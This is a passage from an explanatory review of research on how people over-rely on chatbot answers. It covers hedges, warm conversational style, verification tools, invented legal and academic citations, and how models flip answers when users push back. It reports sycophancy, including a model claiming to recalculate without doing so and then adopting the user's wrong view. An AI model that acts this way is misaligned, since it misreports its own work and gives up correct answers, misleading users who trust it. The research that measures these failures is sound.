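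Participants who saw the AI's answers opened at least one link on about a third of the questions, but on roughly two thirds they reported basing their final answer on their own reading of the linked sources. Poor memory or a wish to look diligent could explain some of this gap, but the researchers suspect that some people counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant wrote that if a link's title agreed with the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer".

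Links don't always support the claims next to them. Journalists in the EBU and BBC study found serious sourcing faults in 31 per cent of the assistants' responses. Every AI answer in the medical experiment had links, so the experiment can't show how much the links increased people's belief in the answers. But few people checked the answers themselves. On a typical question, an estimated 19 per cent of those who saw unhedged AI answers did their own web search, compared with 93 per cent of those who had no AI.

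### Fluency and conversational manner

Good writing can make up for false content in people's ratings of a chatbot. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes research by the university's communication scientists. In that research, users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

Users may have rated those two chatbots equally because the errors lowered a chatbot's rating by as much as fluent writing raised it, and not because they missed the errors or didn't care about them. In that case, accuracy mattered to them about as much as style. This is still worrying, because someone asking about an unfamiliar illness may not notice the errors and would then have little except the style to go on.

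A rating also doesn't show which statements a person believed. Someone might spot a wrong claim, reject it, and still rate the chatbot highly for being pleasant and mostly sensible. Ratings of transcripts are also limited evidence about real use, because the rater doesn't need the answers for anything. The volunteer with dozens of birthdays to find might read the answers less carefully than a rater, while a patient deciding whether to take a drug might read them more carefully. Real users can also ask follow-up questions, which may expose an error or make it more convincing.

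Studies in which people use a chatbot themselves avoid some of these problems. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had US adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change, then compared the text of the conversations with how credible people found them. Positive tone and richer content were associated with higher credibility. But differences between people, such as whether they accepted the scientific consensus and how familiar they already were with ChatGPT, mattered most. The style effects seen in controlled experiments may therefore be a fairly small part of what determines belief in practice, at least on subjects where people already have opinions. Wang's results are correlations, though, and people's prompts would have influenced both the tone of the replies and how they judged them.

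In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar studied conversational manner in an experiment with 477 people, who were told they were testing a new AI health assistant. The Russian newspaper Век, in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), reports that the assistant, Aida, actually followed a fixed script containing false health claims. For some participants, Aida greeted them, made small talk, referred back to earlier details in the chat, and displayed its replies letter by letter as if typing. Others got a version without these features.

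People trusted the conversational version more, even when its claims were absurd. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) gives one example, the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The conversational features added no evidence for this claim, so any extra belief in it was a mistake.

Liao and Sundar explain the effect through the "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people assume that a machine is mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. Conversational features made people less likely to assume this, which was associated with higher trust. These features did not make people think Aida was more accurate or objective. Asking users whether they consider a chatbot accurate may therefore miss part of the reason they trust it.

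The explanation is less certain than the effect. In an earlier conference abstract describing the same design and number of participants, Liao and Sundar attributed the higher trust to social presence, the sense of dealing with another person. The two explanations are compatible, since a chatbot that feels like a person presumably feels less like a machine, but the change suggests that the data don't clearly favor either one.

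*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) supports the main finding. When people used a chatbot to look things up, a warm manner made them agree more often with its wrong answers. However, *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin) found that people taking a difficult quiz were less susceptible to a chatbot's errors when it was polite. Politeness is not the same as warmth or small talk, and "friendly" is probably too broad a category to have a single effect.

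Training a model to be warmer can also make its answers less accurate. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained this way had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, both versions of Aida made the same false claims, so the only harm came from people's extra trust. A model trained to be warm could gain that extra trust while also making more errors.

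### Hedged wording

If unhedged answers are too believable, the obvious remedy is for models to hedge. People do respond to hedges, sometimes very strongly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer in a trivia task, depending on its opening words:

| Opening words | Relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
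| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses for each phrase. Small differences, such as the one between "I am sure it's" (84 per cent) and "I'm sure it's" (88 per cent), therefore mean little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

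Rejecting an answer 96 per cent of the time is right only if the answer is very likely to be wrong, or would be very harmful if it were wrong. "I'm not sure" was also by far the most common hedge that chat models produced in the same study. If a model used it for answers with a 50 per cent chance of being right, people would reject many correct ones. However, the task didn't use answers from real models, so participants probably had little besides the opening words to judge by.

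The medical experiment gives a more realistic estimate, because the hedges came at the start of a full answer with links. Kim, Liao and colleagues divided participants into four groups. One saw no AI answers, and another saw answers without hedges. The other two saw hedges on half the answers, written in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

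| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

People without AI gave the same answer as the AI 58.4 per cent of the time, so seeing its answers raised agreement by about 22 points. First-person hedges lowered agreement by about 6 points and raised accuracy by 9 points, almost to the level of people without AI. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects on both measures, and these could have been due to chance.

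The researchers attribute most of the gain in accuracy to people accepting fewer wrong answers. But they chose the questions so that the AI was wrong half the time. They also placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether a particular answer was right. Hedging helped because it led some people to look elsewhere, and on these questions almost any other source was better than the AI.

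This gives a rough test of when a hedge is worth adding. Let $q$ be the chance that the AI's answer is right and $r$ the chance that users would get it right by themselves. If a hedge makes them set the answer aside and search instead, their chance of being right changes by:

$$r-q$$

People without AI got 74 per cent right. If a hedge leads someone to search instead of relying on the AI's answer, their chance of being right therefore rises by 24 points when the answer has a 50 per cent chance of being right. It falls by 21 points when the answer has a 95 per cent chance. The loss would usually be smaller, because someone who searches after reading an answer can still return to it. Even so, random hedging would be a bad policy for a model that is usually right. Hedges need to fall mostly on answers that are likely to be wrong, which depends on how well they reflect the model's actual uncertainty.

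Steyvers and colleagues estimated how readers would respond if a model's hedges matched its confidence. They had models write explanations with low, medium and high stated confidence, regardless of how confident the models were, then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. With these explanations, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy. This was a simulation, since no participant saw only matched explanations, and people who did might learn to rely on the hedges more.

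Matched hedges did not improve the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants could tell which of the model's answers were doubtful but had no better answers to replace them. People in the medical experiment could search, which is probably why even random hedges raised accuracy there. A hedge on Kalai's birthday would likewise be most useful to a volunteer who could email Kalai to check.

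Hedging some answers may also make the others more believable. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 71 per cent of the hedged answers and 85 per cent of the unhedged ones. People who saw no hedges agreed with 81 per cent. Kim, Liao and colleagues did not test whether the rise from 81 to 85 per cent could be due to chance, and it didn't occur with first-person hedges. But one participant described assuming that the AI was usually correct when it seemed confident. If many people reason this way, hedging most of a model's doubtful answers makes its remaining confident falsehoods harder to catch.

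Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges, which lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal" and therefore hard to trust. Raters who feel the same way would score hedged answers lower in preference training, even when the hedge is justified.

These experiments used answers from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots made more errors and people had less experience with them. The researchers wrote or requested the hedges, so the results depend more on how people read them than on how good the models were. But people who have since got used to chatbots being right may well react differently to "I'm not sure".

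### Warnings and verification tools

Many chatbots display a general notice that AI can make mistakes. A notice that appears with every answer can lower people's confidence overall, which helps if they are too trusting. But it doesn't help them know which answers to doubt unless it leads them to check.

Liao and Sundar tested whether prompts to check would reduce trust in Aida's false claims. One group saw no verification option, a second saw only a cue, a third had to click a button to check the information before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to click it. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a verification button that didn't work. Both report that the cue alone did not lower trust. Only people who clicked and saw the result became more skeptical.

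The people who checked trusted the false claim less, which is unsurprising because the tool told them it was false. The more useful finding is that only 61 of the 122 people who had the choice checked at all, although it took one click and the subject was health. Even a perfect tool would have left the other half's trust in the false claim unchanged.

Yazan and colleagues found a similar split when people searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. Whether people checked depended mainly on the user, with some always checking and others never doing so. An optional tool is therefore likely to help already careful users but do little for those who need it most.

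Requiring a check would reach everyone, but as models improve, users would have to make more checks to catch each error. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong, they have to make about 20 checks to catch one error, and many would soon start clicking without reading. Requiring a check only when the model's internal confidence is low would be more sensible, though it would miss errors the model repeats with high confidence. Liao and Sundar tested the tool only on false claims, so their experiment can't show whether people would trust a correct answer more after a check confirmed it.

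Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate. This may be because careful people check more in general, including by asking a second chatbot. Asking a second chatbot for Kalai's birthday would probably produce a different date, which would at least show the volunteer that something was wrong. A second chatbot would be less useful once the wrong date was on a web page, because both chatbots might find the same page.

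## What people do when the answer is wrong

Suppose a chatbot gets 95 per cent of birthdays right, and a volunteer copies down every date without checking. Five dates in a hundred will be wrong, but a volunteer with no other source would have got nearly all hundred wrong. Copying a date is over-reliance only if the volunteer's own knowledge or a reasonable check would have corrected it, and the finished list doesn't show which dates those are.

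Over-reliance is hard to measure because, when the advice is good, a person who weighs it carefully and a person who accepts anything will both follow it. To tell them apart, researchers have to control the quality of the advice. They can make all of it wrong, so that following it never helps, or they can secretly mix right and wrong answers and see whether people treat them differently.

### When all the advice is wrong

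*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so a language model has little to learn from. Some participants could consult the model Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong, and the others had no AI.

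Participants could decline to answer any question. The researchers measured judgement suspension, a person's choice to give no answer when unsure. They counted blanks, random typing and replies such as "I don't know" as suspension, but not hedged guesses such as "green?".

In the first experiment, people without AI suspended judgement on 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it did so on 6 per cent. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved in advance. The gap was wider this time, with people suspending judgement on 44 per cent of the questions without AI and 3 per cent when they could consult it.

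The other three experiments added financial incentives for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for suspending judgement. Study 2 introduced this rule once, at the start, while Studies 3 and 4 repeated it with every question. In Study 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does above many search results.

| Study | Money at stake | Suspended, no AI | Suspended, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
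|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice unasked) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (advice unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2 without monetary incentives, wrong answers rose from 55 to 89 per 100 questions with the AI. On balance, 16 of the extra 34 replaced "I don't know" and 18 replaced correct answers. So some people must have given a wrong answer when they knew the right one or could have worked it out.

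People with AI were also much surer of themselves. People in Study 2 rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. Without AI or money, the average was 29.6, very close to the 28 per cent of questions they got right. With AI, the average was 75.9, although they got only 10 per cent right.

Money helped a little. In Study 2, people with stakes consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and they got more answers right. They did not suspend judgement significantly more often. In Study 3, with the constant reminders, they did, by 6 points with AI and 9 points without. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on suspension, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Where advice appeared unasked, money raised accuracy only for people who had the AI. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

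The payment rule is the same as a test with a penalty of 1, so a person can expect to gain from answering only when they are more than 50 per cent confident. Even people without AI guessed too much. From the figures for Study 2, they would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions and people with AI about 38 cents, so both groups would have done better to leave every question blank.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers how confident people must feel before they reply. But that threshold may have stayed the same while the AI's answers raised people's confidence above it. People with both AI and stakes were 74 per cent confident on average, and someone that confident is right to answer under this rule. If that is what happened, urging people to say "I don't know" more often would do little, because they wouldn't realize that they didn't know.

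A more basic limit of the design is that participants didn't know the advice was wrong. The researchers argue that following wrong advice can't count as sensible delegation. But most participants had presumably used chatbots that were usually right, and nobody told them how they had done on earlier questions, so expecting a good answer may have been reasonable. The experiments also didn't include advice from a person or a search engine, so the effect might come from having any answer available.

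Step 3.5 Flash is also weaker than the leading models. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three often answered correctly, except on the hardest question, which asked what vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The stakes are also low in film trivia, and a patient might be more careful with a question about a drug. The results show how people react to a wrong answer they can't easily recognize, but they can't be used to estimate how often AI misleads people in daily life.

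### When some of the advice is right

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people AI advice that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, as opposed to delegating a task but still checking the result. Their three main experiments used seven questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five.

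Participants in the AI groups could chat with GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation either way.

The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory. Those without AI got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with AI got 71.0 per cent right when the assistant had the correct answer and 31.5 per cent when it had the wrong one. The figures for the group with AI include the nearly half of questions on which people never opened the chat. When they opened it, they followed correct advice 93 per cent of the time and wrong advice 80 per cent of the time.

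The 80 per cent figure overstates the AI's effect. People often reach these wrong answers by themselves, and the group without AI got more than half the questions wrong, so some people who "followed" the assistant would have made the same mistake anyway. Others may have thought hard and agreed with it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

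Access to the assistant was still worth having. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people who had it got about 51 per cent correct, 5 points more than those who didn't. If $a$ is the share of questions on which the assistant is right, and people use it in the same way whatever that share is, their expected accuracy is:

$$0.315+(0.710-0.315)\,a$$

This exceeds 0.458 once $a$ is above about 0.36. On these questions, even fairly careless use of an assistant that was right 40 per cent of the time would have been better than having no assistant, so it's easy to see how people acquire the habit. But they don't notice when the assistant is wrong. Average confidence was 77 per cent with AI and 65 per cent without, and it did not fall significantly for people who had received more wrong answers.

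The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Without AI, this cut accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. Under time pressure, people who used the assistant at least twice got 71 per cent right when it was correct, but only 12 per cent when it was wrong. They followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72 against 75 per cent of the times they consulted it). The time limit made it harder to replace a bad answer with a good one, and running out of time also counted as a wrong answer.

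In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, not just more suspicious.

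Wrong advice still lowered accuracy among the people who were trying harder, from 64 per cent on a question without AI to 46 per cent on questions where the assistant was wrong. They lost 19 points, compared with 12 in the control group, because they were right more often without AI.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. In the film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid for accuracy without telling people how they were doing, and the benefit was much smaller. The two sets of questions differ too much for a firm comparison, since a person can work out the price of a ball but can't deduce the color of a uniform. Still, feedback plausibly produced much of the improvement, and ordinary users seldom get any. The volunteer, for example, won't learn that a birthday on the list is wrong until a reader complains.

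### People who catch the error

Across all their experiments, Shaw and Nave found that people who consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer followed it 73 per cent of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 20 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly the other 7 per cent. People who rejected wrong answers tended to trust AI less, score higher on a two-minute reasoning test, and enjoy effortful thinking. These are correlations, and reasoning ability presumably helps more with puzzles than with factual questions, such as someone's date of birth.

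In a review of earlier research, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate three steps in how people handle a possible error. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may need checking, verification is checking it, and reliance is letting it affect a decision. Analysis Group (2026), the consulting firm where O'Laughlin works, criticizes researchers in its summary for often failing to distinguish the three. The volunteer might doubt "1 January" and copy it anyway, or might look it up, find a web page with the same mistake, and copy it with more confidence. An experimenter who records only the final answer would count both cases as simple trust.

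All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. Most of the studies also took place outside the setting that interests the reviewers, where a company, hospital or employer offers the chatbot.

In a 2025 experiment by several of the researchers who had tested hedges on medical questions, people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources, which make checking easier, or that contained a visible inconsistency. Explanations by themselves, which can make checking seem unnecessary, increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

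It also helps to know where a system tends to fail. In a 2023 study by Cabrera and others, people who were given descriptions of an AI's typical failures caught more errors in three kinds of task. For the volunteer, such a description might be that chatbots often guess the birthdays of people who aren't famous. General warnings seem to do less. Medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice as readily as students who saw no notice. In another experiment, a warning about AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general, but the specific false claims they then read influenced them just as much.

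Working habits may also affect how much people rely on false answers. Liu and others planted false information in a model's replies while 77 people solved a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip. The people who relied on it least read the task carefully and worked through the material in small steps. Those who relied on it most skipped the reading, pasted whole paragraphs, and sometimes accepted a false statement even after hesitating over it.

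Making people more suspicious doesn't always help them. In an experiment with 400 people, a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer each reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but generally didn't improve people's choice of when to rely on the AI. People can also fail to benefit from answers that are right, and more distrust is unlikely to help with that. In a study of 1,298 members of the public, models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 95 per cent of test scenarios, but people consulting those models identified them less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people using their usual sources.

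### How often users check

Companies that run chatbots can see some of their users' checking in their logs. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) compares conversations with and without an "artifact", such as a document or piece of code that Claude produced. Users who got an artifact were 14.7 percentage points more likely to state their goal clearly, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. The Decoder reports that the sample was nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026, and that about 1,200 of them (12.3 per cent) contained an artifact.

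A 3.7-point drop in checking would be small if users otherwise checked 40 per cent of the time, but it would nearly halve a rate of 8 per cent. People may check a finished product less because it looks trustworthy, or because they can test it elsewhere. For example, someone who asks for code can run it, and that test won't appear in the chat.

A small survey suggests that the logs miss much of the checking users do. When Anthropic asked 129 participants in its Claude Academy how they check the model's work, they usually described comparing it with something external. They named a lack of expertise in the subject as the biggest barrier to checking. People who sign up for training in using Claude probably check more than most, and people tend to overstate how diligent they are. There is no good estimate of how often users check, because the logs don't record outside checks and the survey relies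 on self-reports.

### Invented cases in court

Some lawyers file invented cases even though they have the expertise and a duty to check. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. It had 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), most of them involving people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

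The best-known case is still *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief, which cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the other side and the court couldn't find them, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, less for the original error than for defending it. The lawyers had been told exactly what was wrong, so they had reason to doubt ChatGPT, but they went back to it when they needed a law library.

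*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a different mistake, made more than three years later by a Delaware lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd*. His brief cited real decisions but misdescribed them and quoted sentences that didn't appear in them, so a search for the case names would have found nothing wrong. Once he learned of the false quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the decisions in place. Brinsa notes that the lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had its own AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

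Corrections can also introduce new errors. In June 2026, Masnick, who writes for the website Techdirt, reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that cited more.

Courts generally hold the lawyer responsible for these errors, not the software, but they have been more lenient with customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues also discuss, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. Checking would have caught the error, but the tribunal didn't think the customer should bear the cost of not checking.

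The number of court cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and says of the total, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

Part of the fall may be due to delays in adding cases to the database, which held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, about 1,630 of the cases now listed date from before that day, so roughly 175 of them were added later. A similar share of late additions would raise the third quarter from 376 to about 420, which would still be a decline, but a smaller one. The fourth quarter is only a little over half complete, and its cases have had the least time to reach the database.

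These figures don't measure how often false citations occur, because one enters the database only if an opponent or judge notices it, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. The database also omits false citations that lawyers caught before filing. A rise in the count could mean that lawyers are making more errors or that judges are noticing more of them.

The number of filings written with AI is also unknown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) estimates that more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County in 2026 showed signs of AI drafting, up from almost none in 2022. But a single detector flagged from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints depending on its settings. The researchers had to calibrate their estimate against filings known to contain material invented by AI, and these may not resemble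 filings by people who use AI carefully. Self-represented people are the majority in the database, but without knowing how many of them use AI, we cannot conclude that they check its output less than lawyers do.

### Invented references in research papers

Invented references also appear in professional reports, including one on AI by the accounting firm KPMG (Hale, 2026, in *A major KPMG report on AI*). Scientific papers offer better evidence than reports or court filings, because researchers can count all the references, not only the ones that caused trouble.

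Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large catalogs of publications. Some references had always failed to match, because of typing errors or obscure sources. The researchers used the failure rate from before chatbots became common as a baseline and attributed the later increase above it to AI. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before review, and 0.27 per cent in a sample of published biomedical papers. On SSRN, a similar site for social science and law, it was 1.91 per cent. The researchers estimate about 147,000 invented references for 2025 across the four collections they studied, assuming the trend through August continued.

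The growth in invented references came mainly from papers in which a small share of the references matched no known work, rather than from a few reckless authors. This is what one would expect if authors took suggestions from a model and checked some of them. Papers by small teams had higher rates of invented references. On arXiv, last-named authors on papers with invented references had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. Less experienced authors know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that a false title is odd.

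Later readers missed many of these errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 per cent of invented references got past arXiv's moderators, whose job doesn't include auditing reference lists. They also traced preprints from the biology site bioRxiv to their journal versions and found that 85 per cent of the invented references remained after peer review and editing.

These figures are rates per published reference, so they don't measure how often authors check the references AI gives them. Suppose a fifth of the references a model suggests are invented, about the lowest figure in the experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite. Authors could produce arXiv's rate of 0.39 per cent by taking 2 per cent of their references from AI and checking none of them, or by taking 20 per cent from AI and removing nine in ten of the invented ones.

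Checking a reference is also becoming less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that match no real publication. An author who looks up an invented title may therefore find it listed and conclude that the paper exists. The researchers' own method has the same weakness, because they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. An invented title that enough authors had copied would have passed.

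## What models do when a user disputes an answer

The volunteer could object to the chatbot's "1 January" in several ways. "Are you sure?" is a bare challenge, which offers no other answer and no reason to doubt this one. "I think it's 15 June" states an alternative. The volunteer could also add an argument, such as that a former student remembers a party in June, or cite a source, which might be false. Models respond very differently to these messages, so a test's result depends on which ones the researchers sent.

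A flip is a change of answer after the user disputes the first one. It is harmful if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and helpful if it does the reverse. An overall flip rate doesn't distinguish the two. Take two imaginary models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, after which a user disputes every answer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful flips (out of 80 right answers) | 16 | 4 |
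| Helpful flips (out of 20 wrong answers) | 4 | 16 |
| Overall flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| Right answers afterwards | 68 | 92 |

If $a$ is the share of answers that were right at first, $h$ the share of right answers the model drops, and $r$ the share of wrong answers it corrects, disputing everything changes accuracy by:

$$(1-a)\,r-a\,h$$

If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, disputing every answer improves its accuracy only if $r$, the rate at which it corrects wrong answers, is more than nine times $h$, the rate at which it drops right ones. A model can therefore become less accurate even if it corrects errors much more readily than it drops right answers.

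Some researchers also count changes from one wrong answer to another, such as from "1 January" to "15 June".

### The first experiments

In the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues gave ten models classification tasks, challenged each answer without proposing another, and recorded the final answer. The models changed 46 per cent of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

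Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the changes weren't random. GPT-4 changed 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. But about 88 per cent of its answers had been right at first, so in every 100 questions it changed roughly nine right answers and only three or four wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 6 points.

Small differences in wording had large effects. "Are you sure?" changed 27 per cent of answers, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57 per cent. Disagreeing while claiming a PhD in linguistics changed 47 per cent, so the credential did not make disagreement more effective.

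In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions. They used rebuttals of four strengths, from simple disagreement to a made-up citation, and reported sycophancy in 58 per cent of cases. Models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5 per cent of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent, so about three quarters of the reported sycophancy consisted of corrections. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object that this method counts justified changes of answer as giving in.

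Made-up citations produced the most harmful flips. A user could supply one in good faith, by quoting a reference that another chatbot had invented.

### Objections with and without an answer

Tran separated the objection from any answer it contained. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, first answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then replayed the same conversations with different second messages:

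| User's second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 | 57% |
| Says the answer is wrong, without giving another | 71 | 12 | 30% |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 22% |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 | 83% |

The bare challenge halved the model's accuracy. It made the model drop 60 per cent of its right answers but correct only 15 per cent of its wrong ones. This makes sense if the model didn't have the missing facts, since telling it that a birthday is wrong doesn't supply the right one. (The ten right answers lost in the last row are probably mostly scoring errors, which Tran found to be common in a similar condition.)

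When the user stated an answer, it had a large effect whether or not it was true. Stating a wrong answer alone led to the loss of 77 right answers, compared with 30 when the user also objected explicitly. When Tran tried everyday phrasings, "I think it's" followed by the right answer produced a correction on 29.5 per cent of all questions, compared with 4.5 per cent for "I think you might be off".

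The other models Tran tested, which mostly had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, also corrected far more errors when given the right answer than when asked again. They differed in how well they resisted wrong answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave up only 8 right answers when the user argued for a wrong one, but corrected 50 errors when the user supplied the right one. A model may recognize a right answer that it couldn't produce by itself, and Phi-4 seems to have been fairly good at this.

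### Recalculating and giving in

Larger models can also behave quite differently from one another under the same objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models in about 760,000 replayed conversations. They ran each conversation with and without the user's objection, because a model may change its answer just from being asked again. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26 per cent of its answers when the user did not object.

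One set of questions asked whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly. The researchers did not treat any answer as correct, so these results show only how far each model moved. The table gives the percentage points that each kind of message added to the flip rate:

| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
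| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

GPT-5 mini looks like the most sycophantic of the four models in the first column and one of the least in the second. Across ten of the models, rankings based on stated opinions had almost no correlation with rankings based on disputes (−0.01). Within each kind of message, different wordings produced similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.82 and 0.88. The difference between the two rankings was partly due to the answer format, since it shrank when the models had to answer yes or no. Still, a claim that one model is more sycophantic than another means little unless it specifies the message the testers used.

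The arithmetic problems had right answers, so Huang and Zhang could tell when a model corrected a mistake and when it abandoned a right answer. Each model had to follow a simple program through many rounds and judge whether a counter ended above a threshold. Without an objection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 15 per cent of its second replies. After most of the polite objections, it did so in 70 to 91 per cent, and the large majority of those replies reached the right answer. When a user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, the model's rate of dropping wrong answers was 51 percentage points higher than its rate of dropping right ones.

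Haiku 4.5 dropped right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. In one conversation, it had worked through 54 rounds and reached the right conclusion. After the user disagreed, it wrote that it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a new, incorrect value that supported the user's view.

Most of these models replied without reasoning first, so they might recalculate more often in ordinary use. Recalculation also only works for some questions. Sonnet 4.6 could run through the program again, but it couldn't calculate a fact such as Kalai's birthday.

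### Twenty-five turns of pressure

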